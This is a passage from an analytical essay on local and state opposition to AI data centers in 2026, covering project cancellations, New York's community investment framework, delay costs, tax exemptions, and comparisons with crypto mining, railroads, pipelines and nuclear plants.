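| July–September 2026 | – | 16 projects, $64 billion | Johnson |

Relae's $64 billion matches the old figure by coincidence. It covers only projects that stopped, all within three months. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and ended four with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five. Seven projects had stopped in the same quarter a year earlier.

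The drop in the second quarter of 2026 doesn't show that opposition was easing, because the 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. However, the number of opposition groups did level off. It rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March, according to Fortune (2026), but was only 843 in the next count.

### Why spending rose anyway

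*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In January they planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026, and by October they had raised the plan to $720–740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The original $64 billion is about 9% of the October plan, and the $18 billion of blocked projects is 2.5%.

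The newer counts look much more alarming. In the first half of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $198 billion, while the four companies spent about $305 billion worldwide. But the companies kept raising their spending plans, which would be hard to explain if the $198 billion were all lost spending.

One explanation is that a project's value is spread over many years of construction, and a delayed project can still go ahead. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it. Developers also propose far more data centers than they build. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that planned American data centers add up to 241 GW, a third of it in active development, according to the technology news site CIO Dive. The 4.7 GW canceled in 2025 was 2% of the planned capacity, or about 6% of the capacity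 in active development.

The dollar totals can also understate lost investment, because announced values often seem to leave out the chips. Two of the Virginia projects on Data Center Watch's list, one of 300 MW for $3 billion and one of 50 MW for $500 million, work out to $10 million per megawatt. An AI site with its chips costs several times that. The dollar totals are therefore a poor measure of lost investment, and gigawatts are a better one.

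Delay affects more data center projects than cancellation does, but it's harder to blame on politics, because a company that can't get a transformer will be late even in a town that wants its data center. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the projects due in 2026 would be late. Developers had planned 140 projects for that year, with 16 GW of demand, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition as causes.

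SemiAnalysis, a research firm, rejects the claim that half of American data centers due in 2026 are late. It cites its correct forecast that the cloud company CoreWeave would reach 1.7 GW, though it also describes a site for Oracle that has been delayed to 2029. SemiAnalysis sells its own model of data center construction, so it benefits from finding fault with a rival's estimate.

### New York's terms

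In July, alongside Governor Hochul's moratorium, New York's economic development agency published an outline recommending that data centers contribute $1 million per megawatt of expected utility demand in exchange for local consent. Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) lists some of the permitted uses of the money, including restoring old buildings and other local priorities in energy, infrastructure and the environment.

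The state released the framework on September 15. Ward (2026), in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*, reports that it now recommends "at least" $1 million per megawatt. The framework is still a voluntary guide for local governments negotiating with developers (*New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt*, 2026), so a town can ask for less to attract a project, or for more if its residents are hostile.

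In July, Galaxy Research's *N.Y. Data Center Freeze Tests State’s Leverage With Developers* (2026) had described the framework as a requirement and calculated that the company behind a 250 MW site would begin talks owing $250 million. That is more than twice the $110 million that developers offered in Maryland, which Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* calls the largest deal of its kind in the country. Morales (2026), in *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million*, estimates that New York's towns could receive over $9 billion in total, assuming developers build about 9 GW, most of what they have requested from the state's grid.

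Towns have few earlier deals to compare with such an offer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight signed community benefits agreements, in what it describes as the first analysis of such agreements.

The sum is close to the $240 million that University of Virginia researchers estimated it would cost to give every resident of a median-sized county a $10,000 rebate. But New York's framework directs the money to public projects, and a new school or broadband line may be less persuasive than a check.

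### What a 250 MW site can afford

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50–60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a 250 MW site costs $12.5 billion, of which $8.75 billion is for chips and related equipment and $3.75 billion is for everything else. New York's $250 million is 2% of the total. If the actual cost is a third lower, the share is 3%.

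The payment is proportionally larger for a landlord who constructs the building and leaves the tenant to buy the chips. At $10 million per megawatt, the landlord spends $2.5 billion, and the payment adds 10% to that. Landlords will probably try to pass it on in the rent.

The cost of a delay depends on how much the company has already spent when the delay begins:

cost of a year's delay = (expected profit + money already spent) × r ÷ (1 + r) + value the idle chips lose

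Here r is the yearly return that investors require. The delay makes investors wait a year longer to recover the money already spent and to make a profit. Suppose that r is 10%, that the site is expected to earn $2.5 billion more than it costs, in today's money, and that chips lose a fifth of their value each year. The table compares delays with other political costs for the same site.

| What happens | Cost to the company | Share of $12.5 billion |
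|---|---|---|
| It pays New York's $1 million per megawatt | $250 million, once | 2% |
| It loses an 8% sales tax exemption on chips | $700 million per set of chips | 5.6% |
| Electricity costs 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour | $110 million a year | 0.9% a year |
| Interest rates rise by one percentage point | Up to $125 million a year | 1% a year |
| A year's delay before construction | $230 million | 1.8% |
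| A year's delay with the buildings finished and no chips | $570 million | 4.5% |
| A year's delay with the chips installed and no power | $3.1 billion | 25% |

A company that expects a year's delay before construction would pay roughly New York's full price to avoid it. If its chips were already installed, it would pay up to twelve times as much. Most moratoriums stop projects before construction, when delay costs the least. But the result depends on expected profit. A company that expects to earn $12.5 billion above the site's cost would lose $1.1 billion from even an early delay, because its earnings would start a year later.

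More expensive electricity matters much less to AI companies than it did to miners. An extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would double the power price of a typical mine and force it to close. It would add only about 5% to the 250 MW site's yearly cost of roughly $2.1 billion, most of which is the falling value of the chips. Special tariffs can therefore make data centers pay for the grid without doing much to stop them.

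### Tax exemptions

Losing a tax exemption can cost nearly three times as much as the community payment, and the company pays the tax again whenever it replaces its chips. The $700 million figure is based on New York's usual combined state and local sales tax of about 8%. Hochul has promised to seek to repeal the exemption for large data centers, according to WebWire's July announcement, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

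Legislators find it easier to attack tax exemptions for data centers than the data centers themselves, because they can present a repeal as saving public money. Maine's governor vetoed a data center moratorium, but the state still ended its tax incentives for data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. Data Center Watch also reports that cuts to tax breaks were part of the reason developers suspended major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota in 2025.

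The existing subsidies are hard to defend as a way to create jobs. *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says* (Khalifeh, 2026) describes a Reinvent Albany study that found state and local agencies had given 11 data centers at least $321 million in tax exemptions and cheap power since 2013. The data centers created 298 full-time jobs, which works out to about $1.08 million in subsidies per job. They belong to companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Bloomberg, so the figures don't measure AI investment, but an AI company asking for the same exemption has to justify it despite this record. The study also compares the $12.88 per megawatt-hour that these data centers paid for power with the $244 that households paid for electricity service. That comparison exaggerates the subsidy if only the household figure includes delivery.

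### What investors and companies say

Higher interest rates could do more damage than any single refusal, because lenders could apply them to every project, including those in towns that welcome data centers. An extra percentage point on $730 billion of debt would cost $7.3 billion a year. The four largest companies pay for much of their construction from their own profits, so higher rates would hurt landlords and smaller cloud companies first.

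There is little sign so far that politics has made lenders more cautious. The four companies' plans changed only slightly between July and October. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its plan by the same amount because other companies delivered capacity to it late, Fitzgerald reports. Opposition may have caused some of the delay, but Microsoft didn't say so.

Microsoft told investors in an October 2025 filing that community opposition and local moratoriums could impede its construction. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that Microsoft's lawyers had noticed the issue but is weak evidence of how large it is. The companies have said less to the press. Microsoft declined to comment to Ward on New York's framework, and Amazon, Meta and Google did not immediately respond.

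Researchers at S&P Global expect continued demand for data centers but warn, without singling out politics, that some current plans may be late or never happen. In a press release quoted by CIO Dive, Wood Mackenzie's Ben Hertz-Shargel said developers turned from new projects to existing ones in late 2025 because of long waits for grid connections.

The firms that talk most about political risk usually sell something related to it. Data Center Watch, for example, belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells detailed reports on opposition to data centers. To its credit, it warned in its first study that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies their causes.

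Galaxy Research thinks New York is betting that AI companies need the state more than the state needs them. In its view, if the companies are desperate for electricity, they will pay, and other states will copy the terms. If not, the money will go to friendlier places. Galaxy Research's parent company, Galaxy Digital, owns a data center campus in Texas and would gain if the money went elsewhere. But Texas is getting less friendly too. In September its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to penalize data centers that don't disclose their water use, and in November voters chose a successor who had asked for a moratorium.

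### Three shocks to mining investment

Cryptocurrency miners went through one major political shock and two large drops in revenue within three years. The table estimates their daily income from new coins, using approximate market prices and excluding fees.

| Shock | Daily income from new coins | Hash rate |
|---|---|---|
| China's ban, May to July 2021 | $51 million to $31 million | Fell by 45%, recovered by December |
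| Price collapse, November 2021 to November 2022 | $60 million to $14 million | Rose |
| Halving of the reward, April 2024 | $58 million to $29 million | Dipped, then reached new records |

China's ban switched off more machines than either of the other shocks. It was a disaster for Chinese owners, and it probably also contributed to the fall in Bitcoin's price that spring. But miners elsewhere soon earned about 1.8 times as many coins per machine as before, which gave investors a reason to build in the United States.

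The price collapse of 2022 gave nobody such a reason. The hash rate kept rising because miners were still receiving machines they had ordered when prices were high, and each machine earned less. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy that December. The same month, another miner, Argo, was short of cash and sold its Texas site, Helios, to Galaxy Digital for $65 million. Galaxy now uses Helios for AI.

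At each halving, Bitcoin's software cuts the reward for each block by half. Miners knew the date years in advance and could prepare by buying more efficient machines. A rising coin price later made up for the lost coins. At the October 2025 peak of about $126,000, the 450 new coins a day were worth $57 million, almost the same as before the halving. The price then fell by half by mid-2026, which gave miners another reason to convert their sites to AI, as Core Scientific had begun to do in 2024.

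Falling revenue therefore did more lasting damage to mining investment than politics did, because political decisions affected where miners could operate but whether a mine was worth building at all depended on the coin price. The comparison is limited because no government with power over most of the world's mining banned it after 2021. A ban in both China and the United States would surely have done more damage.

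An AI company's revenue comes from customers, and unlike in Bitcoin mining, no software rule guarantees that other companies will receive the income when one stops. If customers buy less AI than investors expect, investment could fall quickly, even in places that welcome data centers. Politics can also reduce revenue directly, for example if courts force companies to restrict their chatbots.

### AI's greater exposure, and its protections

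AI investment is more exposed to local politics than crypto mining because so much money depends on each site. A large AI data center can also be built in fewer places than a crypto mine, and it usually needs a major grid connection. Each new substation or power line gives opponents another chance to stop the project. In Fairfax County, Virginia, a developer won initial approval in 2024 for a project that officials had shelved two years earlier, and opponents then began fighting the power lines it would need. Building a power plant on the site avoids the need for some power lines, but Data Center Watch finds that on-site plants tend to attract opposition too.

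Local governments also sometimes reopen deals they have already approved. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project in December 2023. A newly elected board voted to renegotiate the deal a few months later.

If a site needs five approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each one, it has a 59% chance of getting all five (0.9⁵). A rich company that needs one site can propose three, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 93% (1 − 0.41³). Opponents can therefore win often without reducing total construction, and wealthy owners are AI's best protection against local refusals.

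The calculation assumes that the three decisions are independent. If all three sites are in the same state, a statewide moratorium stops them at once, so a few large states could restrict investment more than hundreds of towns. The exact terms of a moratorium may matter less. Galaxy Research found only one planned New York project between the legislature's threshold of 20 MW and Hochul's of 50 MW, so replacing her order with the bill would stop few additional projects.

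AI's hundreds of millions of users protect it in a different way. They bring in money that can pay for concessions, and they would object to a rule that took the product away, though they haven't made data centers popular. Federal support is less useful in disputes over data centers because it can't make a county approve a substation.

### Railroads, pipelines and nuclear plants

Cryptocurrency is only one possible precedent, and older industries with large fixed investments suggest other outcomes.

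American railroads were widely used and widely resented. Farmers who depended on them thought they charged too much, and in the early 1870s several Midwestern states limited their rates. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877, and Congress created a federal railroad regulator ten years later. Construction continued anyway, and the network grew from about 93,000 miles in 1880 to 164,000 in 1890. The financial panic of 1893 did far more harm than regulation, and companies with roughly a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. If AI follows this precedent, companies will face controls on their prices and costs but keep building until investors run out of money or confidence. The comparison is imperfect because towns competed for a railroad that would serve them, whereas a chatbot works as well from a data center in another state.

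If data centers follow the pattern of pipelines, opponents will stop some very expensive projects without stopping the industry. The Keystone XL oil pipeline from Canada was in dispute for over a decade. President Obama rejected it, President Trump revived it, and President Biden revoked its permit in 2021, after which the developer gave up. The Mountain Valley gas pipeline in West Virginia and Virginia opened in 2024 at more than twice its original budget, and only after Congress ordered federal agencies to approve it. American gas production reached record levels during these disputes. A pipeline is easier to block than a single building because it needs permission along its entire route, but the power lines to a data center need that too.

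Nuclear power is the worst precedent for AI companies. American utilities canceled about half of the roughly 250 reactors they ordered. Many of the cancellations came before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, as electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and interest rates and construction costs rose. Local opposition added to construction delays, which were ruinous for companies paying interest on half-built plants. On Long Island, a utility built the Shoreham plant for about $6 billion, but the plant never operated commercially. Suffolk County had refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and in 1989 the utility agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar.

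Technology companies have much more cash than those utilities had, and a data center takes far less time to build than a reactor. But technology companies can't recover failed investments from their customers the way a monopoly utility can. The nuclear precedent would fit best if demand for AI disappointed investors while interest rates and local delays were rising, and companies then abandoned sites they had already paid for. Most of the projects in Relae's latest count ended with permit denials and zoning bans, at a stage when a developer usually has much less money at stake.
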